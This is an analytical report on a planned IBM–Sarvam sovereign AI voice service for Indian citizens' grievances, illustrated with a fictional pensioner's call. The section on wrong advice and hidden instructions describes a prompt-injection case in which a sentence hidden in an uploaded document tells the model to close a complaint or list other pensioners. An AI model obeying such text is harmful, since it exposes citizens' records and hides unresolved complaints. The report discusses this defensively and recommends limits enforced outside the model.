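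In August 2026 MeitY was considering a rule that would make online intermediaries follow its advisories, codes of practice and guidelines or risk legal action, an official said in Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026). Intermediaries store or pass on other people's information. A benefits department answering its own callers probably isn't an intermediary, but a company hosting the service might be.

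### What the platform can cover

Sovereign Core can help the customer comply with many of these rules, mostly by storing data, logging activity and restricting access. The customer is still responsible for duties that involve making a legal judgement or talking with a citizen.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What Sovereign Core can do | What the customer has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT-In incident reports | Binding | Record changes and access | Recognise the incident and report it within six hours |
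| CERT-In logs and clocks | Binding | Store its own logs inside the boundary | Set the retention period, collect logs from other systems, provide an official time source |
| Grounds and notices for personal data | Binding from 13 May 2027 | Limit which applications can read which records | Choose the legal ground, write the notices and translate them |
| Accuracy of data used in decisions | Binding from 13 May 2027 | Keep a trace of what the model received and answered | Confirm details with the caller and correct mistakes |
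| Security and breach notices | Binding from 13 May 2027 | Encrypt data, control access, keep evidence | Test backups, write contracts, notify the Board and the people affected |
| Transfers abroad | New rules from 13 May 2027 | Run models locally | Block outside routes and follow any government orders |
| Financial sector rules | Binding on the firms they cover | Keep records and logs on machines in India | Negotiate audit and exit terms, answer to the regulator |
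| MeitY's cloud panel | A condition of most government cloud purchases | Nothing directly | Check the approval of the exact service |
| AI governance guidelines | Advice | Supply evidence about how the system runs | Decide how to apply the principles |

### Indian rules among IBM's templates

IBM's current product page for Sovereign Core lists compliance support for the security standards ISO 27001 and SOC 2, American standards from NIST, and the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. It also mentions "regional sovereignty requirements" without naming the regions. In its announcement with Yotta, IBM calls the planned service "purpose-built for India's regulatory requirements" but names no Indian law among the compliance templates. The full library may include templates for Indian laws, but a buyer can't assume so from IBM's public descriptions.

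The foreign templates would still be partly usable. ISO 27001 covers encryption, access control, logging and backups, which make up most of MeitY's minimum security measures, so a department could probably reuse the ISO 27001 evidence for them with little change.

The GDPR template needs more care because the two laws look alike but differ on breach notices and data retention. Both set a 72-hour deadline for reporting a breach to the regulator. But under European law an organisation can skip that report if the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk, and has to tell the people affected only if the risk to them is high. India's rules require both notices whatever the risk. A department that followed a European procedure could leave thousands of people uninformed and believe it had complied. It might also delete call data too soon, because European law has no general equivalent of India's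 one-year minimum for keeping it.

Some Indian requirements would be easy to add to the compliance centre. A program can check that logs go back at least a year, that they are stored in an Indian data centre, and that every machine sets its clock from an approved source. Other requirements, such as whether a notice makes sense to a Santali speaker, need a person's judgement.

Somebody also has to update an Indian template as the government issues orders and regulators change their rules. Before a pilot begins, a department should ask IBM for the full list of frameworks and check that it names the 2023 Act and CERT-In's directions. If they are missing, the contract should specify who will write the compliance checks and which lawyer will approve them.

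## A citizen's complaint by phone, step by step

The companies give the example of a citizen who phones the government and resolves a grievance in the language they find easiest. Sarvam and IBM have not published a joint design for such a service, so the call below is a reconstruction based on the products they sell and the systems the government already runs. The caller, Kamla Devi, is a fictional widow in eastern Uttar Pradesh who has a basic phone and has not received her November pension.

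"Resolve" overstates what the call can do. It can register her complaint and perhaps explain the delay, but somebody in a pensions office or a bank still has to send the money.

### The national complaints system

Her complaint would go to the state's own complaints portal or to the Centralised Public Grievance Redress and Monitoring System (CPGRAMS), the online platform that central ministries and states share. CPGRAMS handled about 2.7 million complaints in 2024, nearly nine times as many as in 2014, and had more than 111,000 grievance officers by 2025, according to Prokerala's *Govt's CPGRAMS becomes one of world's largest digital public grievance redressal platforms* (2026). There were 1,520,576 complaints between 1 January and 15 July 2026, according to a reply to parliament reproduced by GConnect (2026).

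In August 2024 the government cut the time limit for dealing with a complaint from 30 days to 21. Central ministries averaged 13 days in the first half of 2026. A dissatisfied citizen can appeal, and the standard time for an appeal is 30 days.

The states have far larger backlogs than central ministries. They received 96,190 complaints in June and had 216,032 pending, 26 per cent more than in December, according to PIB's June *CPGRAMS Monthly Report* (2026). Central ministries received 220,909 in July but had only 83,866 pending (PIB, 2026). In Himachal Pradesh, 8,382 of the 8,662 complaints pending in September were more than 21 days old, according to Amar Ujala's *रिपोर्ट में खुलासा* (2026). Uttar Pradesh does better, averaging 25 days per complaint from January to May, although it receives about a third of all state complaints.

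CPGRAMS already has a voice agent, Samadhan Didi, a chatbot that the government launched on 30 May 2026 to take complaints in all 22 scheduled languages, according to News On AIR's *Union Minister Jitendra Singh Launches AI-Enabled CPGRAMS Voice Chatbot 'SAMADHAN DIDI'* (2026). It uses speech and translation models from Bhashini, the government's language programme. The May edition of PIB's *CPGRAMS Monthly Report* (2026) says the chatbot asks questions and then chooses the right department itself, so citizens don't need to know which ministry is responsible. Andhra Pradesh has its own AI chatbot, which had registered 23,100 complaints by September, according to Prokerala's *AI-powered PGRS makes grievance redressal process citizen-friendly, says Andhra govt* (2026).

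A pilot by IBM and Sarvam would have to improve on Samadhan Didi, which already exists. PIB's description of it mentions voice and text but not ordinary phone calls, so a line that works from any phone might be the most useful addition.

### The call

| Step | Component | Data created |
|---|---|---|
| Answering | Phone gateway and application | Caller's number, time, recording |
| Notice and consent | Bulbul | Record of the notice and her reply |
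| Transcription | Saaras | Text of what she said |
| Identity check | Application and pension register | Result of the check |
| Record lookup | Connector to the register | Query and a copy of her payment history |
| Classification | Sarvam's language model | Category and responsible office |
| Read-back | Bulbul and Saaras | Confirmed details |
| Filing | Connector to the complaints portal | The complaint and its number |
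| Reference number | Bulbul and a text message | Delivery record |
| Follow-up | A grievance officer | Action taken, closing note, her feedback |

Sovereign Core would also log these steps, so one call about a missed payment would leave personal data in at least four places: the recording, the transcript, the complaint and the logs.

The application answers in Hindi and uses Bulbul to tell the caller that she is talking to a machine, that the department is recording the call, and that she can press zero for a person. The department may not need her consent to handle a benefit, but if it asks for consent, she must be able to refuse and still complain. The likely problem is that she agrees without understanding the notice, just to get on with the call, so the notice should be short.

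Kamla then explains the problem. Many people in eastern Uttar Pradesh speak Bhojpuri, which is not one of the 22 languages Saaras supports, and the model may transcribe it as poor Hindi. The government plans to add Bhojpuri to Samadhan Didi, according to Tech Observer. Another common failure would be picking up a second voice. If her son prompts her from across the room, his words may end up in her transcript.

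To prove her identity, she enters her pension number on the keypad and reads out a one-time code that the application sends to her registered phone. This fails if the registered phone belonged to her late husband. The wrong person can also pass the check, such as a relative who shares the phone and has been taking her pension. Biometrics wouldn't help much here. India Gazette's *Govt develops AI-HI hybrid grievance redressal model to boost citizen satisfaction* reports that the government added face recognition to pensioners' yearly proof of life because elderly people's fingerprints can be unreliable. But a basic handset can't scan a face. The department should probably require strong proof before the agent reads out payment details and much less before it accepts a complaint. If the check fails, the agent can still take the complaint and leave an official to verify it.

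Next, a connector fetches her payment history. The department would need a separate connector for each register. Bhavishya, for example, tracks pensions for the central government's civilian employees, but a widow on a state pension would be in a different system. The danger is that the record may be wrong. For example, the register might show the November payment as sent when the bank had returned it because her account was dormant. An agent that relies on the register would tell her she has been paid. PIB describes the same problem with refunds that airlines recorded as "processed" when passengers had received nothing. The agent should tell her what the record shows, ask whether the money has reached her account, and file the complaint if it hasn't.

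A language model then chooses a category and an office. Citizens often find this hard. PIB found that most complaints in the labour ministry's "Recruitment" category were about unpaid salaries and other dues. In July, a quarter of the railway ministry's new complaints were in the category "Others". A model that has the caller's full account could well choose better than a citizen using a menu. If it chooses wrongly, the complaint may spend a week or two with an office that can't help, so officers need an easy way to forward it without closing it.

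Bulbul reads the details back and Kamla confirms them. The connector files the complaint and receives a number from the portal. If the portal is slow to respond, the model might give Kamla a false confirmation or file the complaint twice. The application should therefore let Bulbul read out only a number that the portal has returned. Bulbul reads the number in small groups and repeats it, and the application sends it by text message. Kamla may still lose the number, so the service should be able to find the complaint from her pension number.

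After that, progress depends on an official. In July the Department of Posts took an average of 3 days to resolve a complaint, and the petroleum ministry took 48. A better phone agent would not have shortened either time much.

### How long the caller waits

After Kamla finishes a sentence, the service has to notice that she has stopped, finish the transcript, compose a reply and start to speak. These times are illustrative:

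| Stage | Milliseconds |
|---|---|
| Silence that marks the end of her turn | 600 |
| Last words of the transcript | 150 |
| First sentence of the reply | 500 |
| First sound from Bulbul | 200 |
| Phone and internal networks | 150 |
| Total | 1,600 |

People in conversation usually answer within about a fifth of a second, so she would notice a 1.6-second pause, but she could still hold a conversation. The largest part of the pause is the silence at the start, while the agent waits to see whether she has finished speaking. Halving that wait would make the agent feel quicker, but it would also make the agent interrupt callers who pause while reading out a number. The application could wait longer after asking for a number.

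The 500-millisecond figure for the reply assumes that the language model takes 200 milliseconds to read the conversation and 300 to write 30 tokens, at 100 tokens a second. Writing 500 tokens of reasoning first would add five seconds of silence, so the department should use the conversational form of the 105B model. Classification need not add much delay if the department can get Prism, which responds in 44 milliseconds, to run on its own machines.

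An old government database could easily take longer to respond than all the AI models combined. If the pension register takes four seconds, the agent should tell the caller it is looking up her record, so she doesn't think the line is dead.

### How many calls arrive at once

Suppose the service receives 20,000 calls a day, a tenth of them in the busiest hour, and each lasts five minutes. These inputs are also illustrative. The average number of calls in progress during that hour is the number of calls multiplied by their length:

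**2,000 calls × 5 minutes / 60 minutes ≈ 167 simultaneous calls**

A department that bought exactly 167 lines would have too few, because calls don't arrive evenly. If callers phone at random and don't retry, the standard formula for telephone lines gives about a 6 per cent chance of a busy signal. Nearly 120 people would fail to get through in that hour, compared with two or three if the department had 200 lines.

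If a bank rejects a whole payment file, thousands of widows may call about their missing pensions on the same morning. A recorded message saying that the November payment is late for everyone in the district would help them more than filing thousands of separate complaints.

If the language model gives 20 replies in a 300-second call and spends 0.8 seconds writing each one, it is busy for 16 seconds of that call. With 167 calls in progress, it would be writing about nine replies at once on average. It still needs quick access to all 167 conversations. The compressed 105B model leaves 31 GB free on one card, or about 186 MB per call, and the department should test whether that is enough before it buys hardware.

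### How many complaints contain a mistake

Suppose a complaint needs five details from the caller: her name, village, pension number, bank account and the missing month. If the service captures each one correctly 97 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is:

**0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86**

The other 14 per cent of calls, about 2,800 of the 20,000 a day, contain a mistake, even though the accuracy rate for a single detail sounds high.

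| Design | Complaints with a mistake, per day |
|---|---|
| Five spoken details, no read-back | about 2,800 |
| Five spoken details, read-back rescues four in five | about 570 |
| Two spoken details, no read-back | about 1,200 |
| Two spoken details, read-back rescues four in five | about 240 |

Read-back is clearly worth the time. If it adds 20 seconds to each call, the average load in the busiest hour rises only from 167 calls to 178. The table also shows the value of asking the caller for less. With a verified pension number, the application can take her name, village and bank account from the register, so she only has to supply the number and the month.

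The 97 per cent figure and the rescue rate are both assumptions. The errors are probably not independent either, because a bad line tends to spoil several details at once. If all the errors fell in the same calls, only 600 complaints a day would contain one, but those complaints would be badly wrong, and the callers would also have trouble hearing the read-back. Some people say "yes" out of politeness or to show that they are listening, so asking "is the month October or November?" is safer than asking whether everything is correct.

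### Wrong advice and hidden instructions

An officer can find a mistake in a filed complaint, but wrong advice may leave no trace. If the agent tells Kamla that she no longer qualifies, she might hang up without complaining, and the call would appear in the statistics as short and successful. This is a real risk with the models on offer, since the earlier 105B model guessed far more often than it declined to answer in an outside test of factual recall.

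The department can limit the damage by restricting the agent to reporting the status of a payment and reading out explanations that officials have approved. The agent shouldn't decide who is eligible, and it should never refuse to file a complaint because the caller seems to be wrong. Staff should also listen to a sample of the calls that ended without a filed complaint.

Documents can be used to manipulate the language model. Kamla's son might send a photograph of her bank passbook from his own phone, and Sarvam Vision would turn it into text for the model. Someone could add a sentence to such a document telling the model to mark the complaint as resolved or to list every pensioner in the village. The model might follow it, because language models can't reliably distinguish the text they are supposed to read from the instructions they are supposed to follow. The attacker might be a middleman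 who fills in forms for a fee, and the citizen might not know about it. An instruction in the complaint itself can work the same way if an official later asks a model to summarise it.

Adding a line to the model's instructions to ignore such sentences helps a little, but the department shouldn't depend on it. Limits outside the model are much stronger. The application can accept only a few fixed fields from a document, such as a name and an account number. The gateway can restrict the call to the one record the caller has proved is hers, and only an official's account should be able to close a complaint or change bank details. With these limits, the model may still follow the hidden sentence, but it can't open other records or close a complaint.

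### Complaints that officials close too soon

Officials in India's complaints system sometimes close a complaint without fixing anything, a serious problem that predates the system's use of AI. PIB's July report examined about 50 case reports in each of ten common categories. In complaints about frozen accounts at the post office's bank, citizens repeatedly wrote that the account was still frozen after officials had marked the matter resolved. Departments often forwarded ration card complaints to the state government and closed them. The sample included only cases with feedback from the citizen, who may have been unhappier than most, but the pattern appears in nearly every category.

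The feedback call centre's results for the states are also poor. In May it collected feedback on 32,283 state complaints. It counted 13,799 as resolved, and 8,977 of those citizens were satisfied, which is 28 per cent of all the complaints it followed up. Jitendra Singh, the minister responsible, has acknowledged that people often remained dissatisfied after officials had disposed of their complaints. The government's answer is to combine AI with human handling. India Gazette quotes Singh as saying that AI alone "may not be giving the optimal results".

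The way the government scores its ministries may encourage them to close complaints early. The share of complaints that a ministry resolves within 21 days counts for about 20 per cent of its score, more than any other item. Citizens' satisfaction counts for 15 per cent, and the June formula in PIB (2026) also counted partial and delayed resolutions as satisfied. At the labour ministry, 45 per cent of the people who took a feedback call were satisfied, but the formula gave 51 per cent.

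A language model could make this worse by helping officials write convincing closing notes faster. It could also help a lot if the department changes the requirements for closing a complaint. For a missed pension, the application could check that the bank has credited the money and then phone Kamla to ask whether she has it. If she says no, the complaint would stay open and go to a more senior officer. Chhattisgarh similarly promises that its phone helpline will automatically escalate a complaint when the citizen is dissatisfied, according to The Hitavada's *Sai inaugurates CM Helpline, 1076* (2026).

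The top official in the finance ministry's Department of Financial Services personally reviews 20 randomly chosen closed complaints a month, according to webindia123's *Finance Ministry strengthens pension grievance redressal through senior-level monitoring* (2026). These spot checks give staff a reason to be careful, but 20 cases are too few to measure how often complaints are falsely closed. The margin of error could be as wide as 22 percentage points either way, compared with about five for 400 cases.

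### Reaching a person

Kamla should be able to press zero to reach a member of staff at any point, including during the opening notice. The application should also transfer her automatically if it fails twice to understand the same answer, if she sounds distressed, or if she speaks a language Bulbul doesn't support. The member of staff should see the transcript and the details collected so far, so that Kamla doesn't have to start again. At night, when nobody is on duty, the application can book a callback and give her a time.

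Letting callers speak to a person costs money, so a department could be tempted to hide the option. If a tenth of the 20,000 daily callers want a person and each conversation takes ten minutes, staff will spend about 333 hours a day on the phone. At six hours of calls per shift, that takes about 56 people. If the department budgets only for the AI, those 2,000 callers will have nobody to talk to.

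People who prefer to complain in person can visit one of more than 500,000 Common Service Centres, local offices where an operator helps people use government websites. The centres registered 9,475 complaints in July. The phone service should give the centres access to its complaint numbers, so that an operator can look up what the agent filed.

### How to tell whether the service helps

The number of calls is easy to report, but it can rise while the service gets worse. Uttarakhand's helpline received a record number of complaints in August while its resolution rate fell from 69 to 12 per cent, according to Amar Ujala's *उत्तराखंड* (2026). Some of that fall may be due to the newest complaints still being open. Giving every complaint the same number of days before counting it would remove that effect.

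Appeals are an imperfect measure too. Appeals to central ministries fell from 32,269 in June to 19,778 in July, although complaints rose. The government also switched to a new feedback call centre in July. It seems more likely that fewer dissatisfied people got a call prompting them to appeal than that officials suddenly handled complaints better.

For missed pensions, better measures would be:

- the share of callers who have their money within 30 days, according to both the bank and the caller
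- the share of closed complaints that the citizen agrees are resolved, counting people who didn't answer separately
- mistakes in names, numbers and months, from a random sample of recordings
- wrong or misleading advice in the same sample, including calls that ended without a complaint
- how many people gave up, phoned again about the same problem, or waited too long for a member of staff

The department should break these down by language, district and sex, because good results in Hindi could hide a service that barely works in Odia. It should also count the complaints it prevents, because repairing one faulty payment file may do more good than handling a month of calls well. Singh pointed out that the same complaint from different parts of the country signals a fault in the system.

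These numbers are of little use without a comparison. For the first few months, the department could randomly send callers to the new agent or the existing helpline, with a person available on both. If callers sent to the agent get their pensions sooner, and no language group does worse, the department would have a good reason to expand the agent's use.

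## From pilots to working services

A department can run such a comparison only once it has a live service, and IBM and Sarvam have not announced one. IBM's list of Indian press releases shows no joint pilot, customer or result up to 23 November 2026. Sarvam's page about the partnership named no customer as of 1 September. The lack of announcements doesn't mean the partnership has failed, because a department may be trying the system privately and four months is a short time in government purchasing. For now, the best evidence is each company's separate work.

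### After the demonstration

A demonstration needs only a phone, a few invented records and a good script, but to answer Kamla Devi, the widow whose November payment is missing, a pensions department needs several things that neither IBM nor Sarvam can supply.

Before a pilot becomes a working service, it needs one official who answers for it and can switch it off. An IT department often runs the pilot, while the pensions department knows the rules and makes the payments. If the agent gives wrong advice, each may expect the other to fix it. Senior officials in India also change posts often, so this duty should be attached to a post. Otherwise it may lapse when the person who championed the pilot leaves.

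The owner then has to get access to records. A few thousand old cases with the names removed are enough for a pilot, but a live service has to read the current pension register, which another agency may run. That agency must agree on which fields the application can read, how many requests the database can take, and how to handle calls when the database is down for maintenance at night. Bharat Core, the set of connectors to Indian government systems that IBM announced in October, could shorten the programming, but the owner would still have to negotiate these terms with the agency.

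The next step is funding. India's financial year starts on 1 April, so a state that liked a demonstration this winter would probably seek money in the 2027–28 budget. The service would then almost certainly open after the data protection law takes full effect on 13 May 2027. The budget has to cover machines, software support, phone minutes and staff. Most of these costs may not be visible during a pilot, because suppliers often lend equipment and engineers for free.

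A free pilot doesn't entitle its supplier to the contract either. Indian public bodies normally have to invite competing bids for a purchase of this size, so IBM and Sarvam could do all the early work and still lose the contract. But officials who have seen only one product tend to write its features into the tender, and a tender that copied IBM's description of Sovereign Core might attract only one serious bidder. A fairer tender would describe what the service must do, such as take a complaint in Odia or keep running when the outside internet link fails.

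Government applications also normally need a security audit before they go live, and CERT-In, the national cybersecurity agency, keeps a list of approved auditors. An ordinary audit looks for weak passwords, unpatched software and ways into the database. For a voice agent, the auditors should also try to make it read out someone else's record and test whether it follows instructions hidden in an uploaded document. IBM released three versions of Sovereign Core in less than four months, so the contract should specify which changes require a new audit.

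The acceptance tests come next and decide whether the department takes the system and pays for it. Ten test calls are too few, because a service that made a mistake in about one complaint in seven, as in the earlier illustration, would still get through all ten without an error about a fifth of the time. To measure an error rate of around 5 per cent to within 2.5 percentage points, a department needs about 300 test calls. It needs that many in each language, because the models are much better at some than at others. Ten languages would take 3,000 calls, or 250 hours at five minutes each, and somebody then has to check every complaint against the recording. The callers should be ordinary pensioners on their own phones, and the department should set the pass mark before the first call.

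The department also has to hire people before the service opens, to take over from the agent when callers ask for a human. Starting with one district and one language would keep the service small and easy to stop.

### IBM's GovTech centre in Lucknow

IBM's centre in Lucknow can help with the technical part of this. IBM describes it as a place to design, test and scale AI for government, with designs that other departments can copy. But the centre cannot give the application access to a live pension register or approve a budget.

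The partnership's main strength may be IBM's relationship with the Uttar Pradesh government. When IBM planned a software laboratory in Lucknow in April 2025, the chief minister, Yogi Adityanath, promised "full support" and said he wanted to develop the city as an "AI city", according to IBM (2025). The laboratory now shares a campus with an IBM consulting centre. IBM also agreed in July 2025 to work on air-quality monitoring with a research centre at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Kanpur.

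The chief minister's backing could persuade a reluctant department to share its records. It could also make officials slow to report that a pilot had failed, since the state has presented the investment as a source of jobs and prestige. Publishing a pilot's targets before it begins would make a bad result harder to hide.

IBM signed its two memorandums with the state when the Lucknow centre opened in February, and none of its Indian press releases in the following nine months announces a working public service from the centre. The memorandum on AI uses is with the IT department, so a pensions pilot would still need someone in the department that pays pensions to take charge of it.

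### What each company has agreed and delivered

Companies and governments use "partnership" for very different things. A memorandum of understanding records what two sides intend to do and usually doesn't oblige anyone to pay. A contract or an approved budget commits money. A launch means people can buy or use something, and a measured result shows what changed for them.

| Project | Furthest stage made public | Users or money | Published outcome |
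|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam and the Aadhaar authority | In use | 40 million residents | – |
| Sarvam and the National Health Authority | In use | 1.4 million people reached | 42 per cent more enrolments a day |
| Sarvam and Maharashtra | Approved spending | 2,500 officials, ₹11.26 crore over two years | – |
| Sarvam and Odisha | Memorandum | – | – |
| Sarvam and Tamil Nadu | Announced partnership | – | – |
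| Sarvam and the armed forces | Five-year memorandum | – | – |
| IBM and BharatGen | Announced collaboration | – | – |
| IBM and Andhra Pradesh | Announced plan | – | – |
| IBM and Gujarat | Statement of intent | – | – |
| IBM and Yotta | On sale since 29 September 2026 | – | – |

Sarvam has the stronger record in live public services, though the user counts and the one outcome in the table are its own figures.

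### Sarvam's work for governments

The system that most resembles the IBM proposal belongs to the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), which runs Aadhaar. UIDAI's agreement with Sarvam was a memorandum, but UIDAI announced that Sarvam had already delivered a system for the authority's air-gapped data centre. Voice agents warn people of suspicious attempts to use their Aadhaar number and ask them about a recent enrolment or update, partly to catch operators who overcharge. The first ten languages did not include Bengali, the most widely spoken language in India after Hindi, though UIDAI promised to add more languages.

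Sarvam's *Aadhaar activates voice agents for 4 crore Indians* puts the number of residents served at 40 million. NVIDIA, which has invested in Sarvam, writes that the same system serves "India's entire population", about 35 times as many people. Even the lower figure counts the people reached and doesn't measure how they benefited. UIDAI could publish how many cases of overcharging the agents found, how many people got their money back, and how many fraud alerts were false.

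The agreement was for one year with an option for a second, according to Telecom Live's *UIDAI partners with Sarvam AI to deploy GenAI solution for Aadhaar services*. It began in March 2025, so a second year would end around March 2027. A paid renewal after that would be better evidence that UIDAI is satisfied than the 40 million figure. The project does show that Sarvam can install its voice system in a government's closed data centre without Sovereign Core, which IBM announced ten months after the agreement began.

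The only published outcome comes from the National Health Authority, which runs public health insurance. Sarvam's agents phoned older people to encourage them to enrol in an insurance scheme for senior citizens. The service went live in under two weeks and reached 1.4 million people, according to Sarvam's *NHA reached 1.4 million citizens to drive scheme awareness*. Sarvam reports elsewhere that daily enrolments rose by 42 per cent.

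That is a large increase, but it isn't clear how much of it the calls caused. Enrolment campaigns often involve local officials, posters and news coverage as well. If the authority had left a random tenth of the phone numbers uncalled, it could have compared enrolment in the two groups.

These calls are also easier to handle than complaints. The authority chooses the subject and time of the call, and the agent can be useful with little access to personal records. A pensioner who calls about missing money may raise any subject, and a wrong answer could make her lose her pension. Two weeks is therefore a poor guide to how quickly a complaints line could open.

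Another Sarvam project shows why call figures need careful reading. Sarvam's agents connected with 420,000 people to build profiles of the needs of people with disabilities. Sarvam reports an "engagement rate" of 83 per cent, but the calls produced 51,000 profiles, or about one for every eight people. Its agents also collect feedback for Karnataka on Sakala, a state scheme that sets time limits for public services. This is similar to phoning Kamla to ask whether her money has arrived, so detailed results from Karnataka would be useful to any department planning a complaints line.

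Maharashtra has published the clearest price. According to Outlook Business' *Maharashtra Clears ₹11.26 Cr Sarvam AI Deployment For Govt Departments*, the state approved ₹11.26 crore over two years for about 2,500 officials to use Indus, Sarvam's AI workspace, after a committee under its most senior civil servant cleared the proposal. The first year's "indicative" cost of ₹5.63 crore comes to about ₹22,500 per official, or roughly $20 a month. These figures don't show what a phone service would cost, because that depends on the number and length of calls.

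According to Sarvam, officials will use Indus to research policies, draft notes and replies, summarise documents and make scanned records searchable. This is a sensible place for a government to start because an official can correct a bad draft before it reaches a citizen. Open Magazine's *Maharashtra Puts AI to Work* reports that the system will run on audited infrastructure in India and that the state will be able to inspect it. The right to inspect suggests that someone else will operate the machines, in which case Maharashtra has accepted less control than Sovereign Core is meant to provide.

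Sarvam's other state agreements are at an earlier stage. In its February announcement, Sarvam describes a memorandum with Odisha for a data centre that would serve the state's mines, heavy industry and job training, and sell capacity to other states. In Tamil Nadu, it plans a research park with IIT Madras, an advice service for 7.9 million farming households and a single AI helpline for welfare and public services. The helpline is almost exactly what IBM and Sarvam propose to build, but Sarvam doesn't mention IBM in the Tamil Nadu plan. In Goa, Sarvam had only attended a virtual meeting, where it "expressed interest" in helping with the state's AI plans, according to the Government of Goa's *Virtual Session with Sarvam AI*.

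The armed forces agreement of 27 October 2026 is much broader. Sarvam will design, develop and deploy AI for operations, training and decision support in all three services. IANS lists target acquisition among the defence ministry's priorities, with humans overseeing operational decisions. Sarvam's separate Chanakya division will do the work, using models including the 105B. The agreement runs for five years, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Inks 5-Year Pact With Defence Ministry For AI Projects* (2026), but it is still a memorandum. The joint headquarters "facilitates" its several projects, so the real commitments will probably come project by project. Outsiders may learn little about the results, since armed forces rarely publish how well such systems work.

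### IBM's work for governments

IBM's closest precedent for the Sarvam partnership is its collaboration with BharatGen, a government-funded model builder under the leadership of IIT Bombay. IBM (2025) announced it in September 2025, ten months before the Sarvam agreement. Nischal's *IBM, BharatGen partner to accelerate AI adoption in India* (2025) lists the planned work:

- templates that combine BharatGen's models with IBM's, including Granite
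- demonstrations on IBM and Red Hat software
- tools for preparing training data
- a governance framework
- tests for Indian languages and subjects
- joint research on model design

The first two items closely resemble the "solution accelerators" and demonstrations in the Sarvam agreement. BharatGen next appears in IBM's list of Indian press releases in February 2026, when Andhra Pradesh announced its plan for a sovereign AI framework. The visible follow-up to the first plan was therefore another plan five months later, and the same could easily happen with the Sarvam partnership.

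IBM says that it, BharatGen and the cloud company NxtGen will advise Andhra Pradesh on the framework's "design, architecture, and operating model". All three also supply the kinds of products such a framework would need. The state should have someone independent write the tender, or the design may favour the advisers over their competitors.

IBM has an advisory role in Gujarat too. On 29 June 2026, IBM (2026) announced that it intends to set up a centre for industrial AI with the state's science and technology department and a research organisation, IAIRO. The centre would run demonstrations, pilots and training for sectors such as manufacturing and energy, so it has little to do with citizens' complaints. IBM's list of press releases shows that it signed a memorandum with the same department exactly two years earlier, and others with MeitY, the IT ministry, in 2023 and C-DAC, a government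 computing centre, in 2024.

IBM has done more than sign memorandums. In 2023, for example, the state-owned gas company GAIL opened a central office for handling suppliers' invoices, with IBM Consulting as its partner and the software already live. This is a better sign that IBM can get a large system running inside a public body than any of its AI announcements. But a voice agent's mistakes are much harder to spot than errors in invoices, which can be checked against orders.

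The Yotta project is the furthest along of IBM's recent AI plans. In May, IBM and Yotta planned a platform on Yotta's Shakti Cloud for AI agents that handle tasks in personnel, finance, purchasing and customer support. The platform went on general sale on 29 September, but IBM's announcement list does not show how many customers have ordered it.

In May, IBM planned to offer Sovereign Core on Shakti Cloud separately, so the September launch doesn't mean a department can order that too. If it can, Shakti would be a convenient place for a joint pilot, because Sarvam trained its two main models on Shakti processors and a department could rent a few GPUs there before deciding whether to buy its own.

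On 13 October, IBM also signed a memorandum with the ministry's MeitY Startup Hub to give start-ups access to technology and mentors. The same day, it announced Bharat Core at its Think conference, according to Hindustan Times' *IBM partners with MeitY to boost India’s deep-tech startups* (2026). Bharat Core may be the more useful of the two for a complaints service, but a department should ask to see a connector working with its own register, since old state databases vary widely.

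### Other partners and other routes

Neither company has treated the partnership as exclusive. On 1 October, two months after the Sarvam announcement, IBM expanded its research collaboration with IIT Bombay, BharatGen's lead institution. IBM has good reason to support several model builders, because customers are more likely to trust a platform that doesn't tie them to one. Sarvam gains from having several platforms for the same reason.

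Government departments can also get Sarvam's open models through Bhashini, the government's national language programme, which now offers them on its platform, according to Digital India. Samadhan Didi, the national complaints chatbot, already uses Bhashini, so the government could try Sarvam's language models there without involving IBM or starting again.

IBM has to show that Sovereign Core is worth adding. Its case is strongest for a state that wants many departments to share one platform and has engineers to run it. A single department with one phone line might do better with a direct contract like UIDAI's. Tenders could let companies bid for the platform and the models separately as well as together. This would show what the combination costs and let a state pair Sovereign Core with BharatGen's models or run Sarvam's models on another platform.

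## How much control India gains

A state can run Sarvam's models without IBM, so the case for adding Sovereign Core depends on how much extra control the platform gives. At the launch the partners argued that sovereign AI "is not simply about where AI runs", as IANS's *IBM-Sarvam AI Partnership Strengthens India's Sovereign Tech* (2026) reported. Sovereignty is too broad an idea to test in one go, but a buyer can ask four narrower questions about each part of the system:

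- Who can read the data?
- Who can stop the service?
- Who can change it?
- Who could replace the part?

The answers in the table assume that a state installs everything in its own data centre and runs it with its own staff, which is the most independent version of what the companies propose. A state that rents the machines or hires an operator has less control.

| Part | Who can read the data | Who can stop it | Who can change it | Who could replace it |
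|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | The state's administrators | The state, though Washington can block the next order | The maker, through drivers that the state installs | Other foreign chipmakers |
| Platform | The state's administrators | The state | IBM writes the updates and the state decides when to install them | Another Kubernetes supplier, after months of work |
| Support | IBM, for any files the state sends | IBM or the US government | IBM | Local firms for the open-source parts, probably nobody for IBM's own code |
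| Language models | The state's administrators | The state | The state or Sarvam | Any open-weight model, after tests |
| Speech models | The state's administrators | Depends on the contract | Sarvam | Open Indian models, after tests |
| Staff | They can read most of it | They can | They can | New engineers, after training |

The state does well on the first two questions. It depends on foreign companies mostly for things it will need later, such as security updates or replacement processors. The effects of a cut-off would therefore be gradual and leave time to respond, which is much better than relying on a hosted service that can be shut off overnight.

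### An American company and American law

IBM's own definition of a sovereign boundary rules out reliance on "foreign legal authority", but IBM is American, as are its subsidiaries Red Hat and HashiCorp, which make much of the platform. American courts and officials can give all three companies orders, however the software is designed. The effect of such an order depends on what IBM holds.

The CLOUD Act, which the US Congress passed in March 2018, is the law that worries foreign governments most. It settled a dispute over emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland and refused to give American investigators. Under the Act, investigators with a warrant or another legal order can require a provider of communications or remote computing services to hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever it stores that data. This includes data that an American cloud company holds in Mumbai,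 so storing data in India does not by itself protect it.

The same phrase also limits the Act. When a state runs Sovereign Core itself, IBM has no copy of the pension records and no password to the machines. The Act may not cover IBM at all when it only sells software. If it does, a warrant would get investigators IBM's contracts and correspondence with the state, but not Kamla Devi's payment history. The Act also doesn't require companies to be able to decrypt their customers' data. Red Hat claims the design protects "data and controls from external access requests", which is mostly fair for the data.

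Personal data is most likely to leak through technical support. When something breaks, IBM has customers upload diagnostic files through a secure link and recommends that they remove personal details first. Logs from a voice service could easily contain phone numbers, pension numbers or parts of a transcript. If an engineer uploads them unedited, IBM possesses them, and an American court can demand them. The state should use a program to remove personal details from these files and have a second person check them before they are uploaded.

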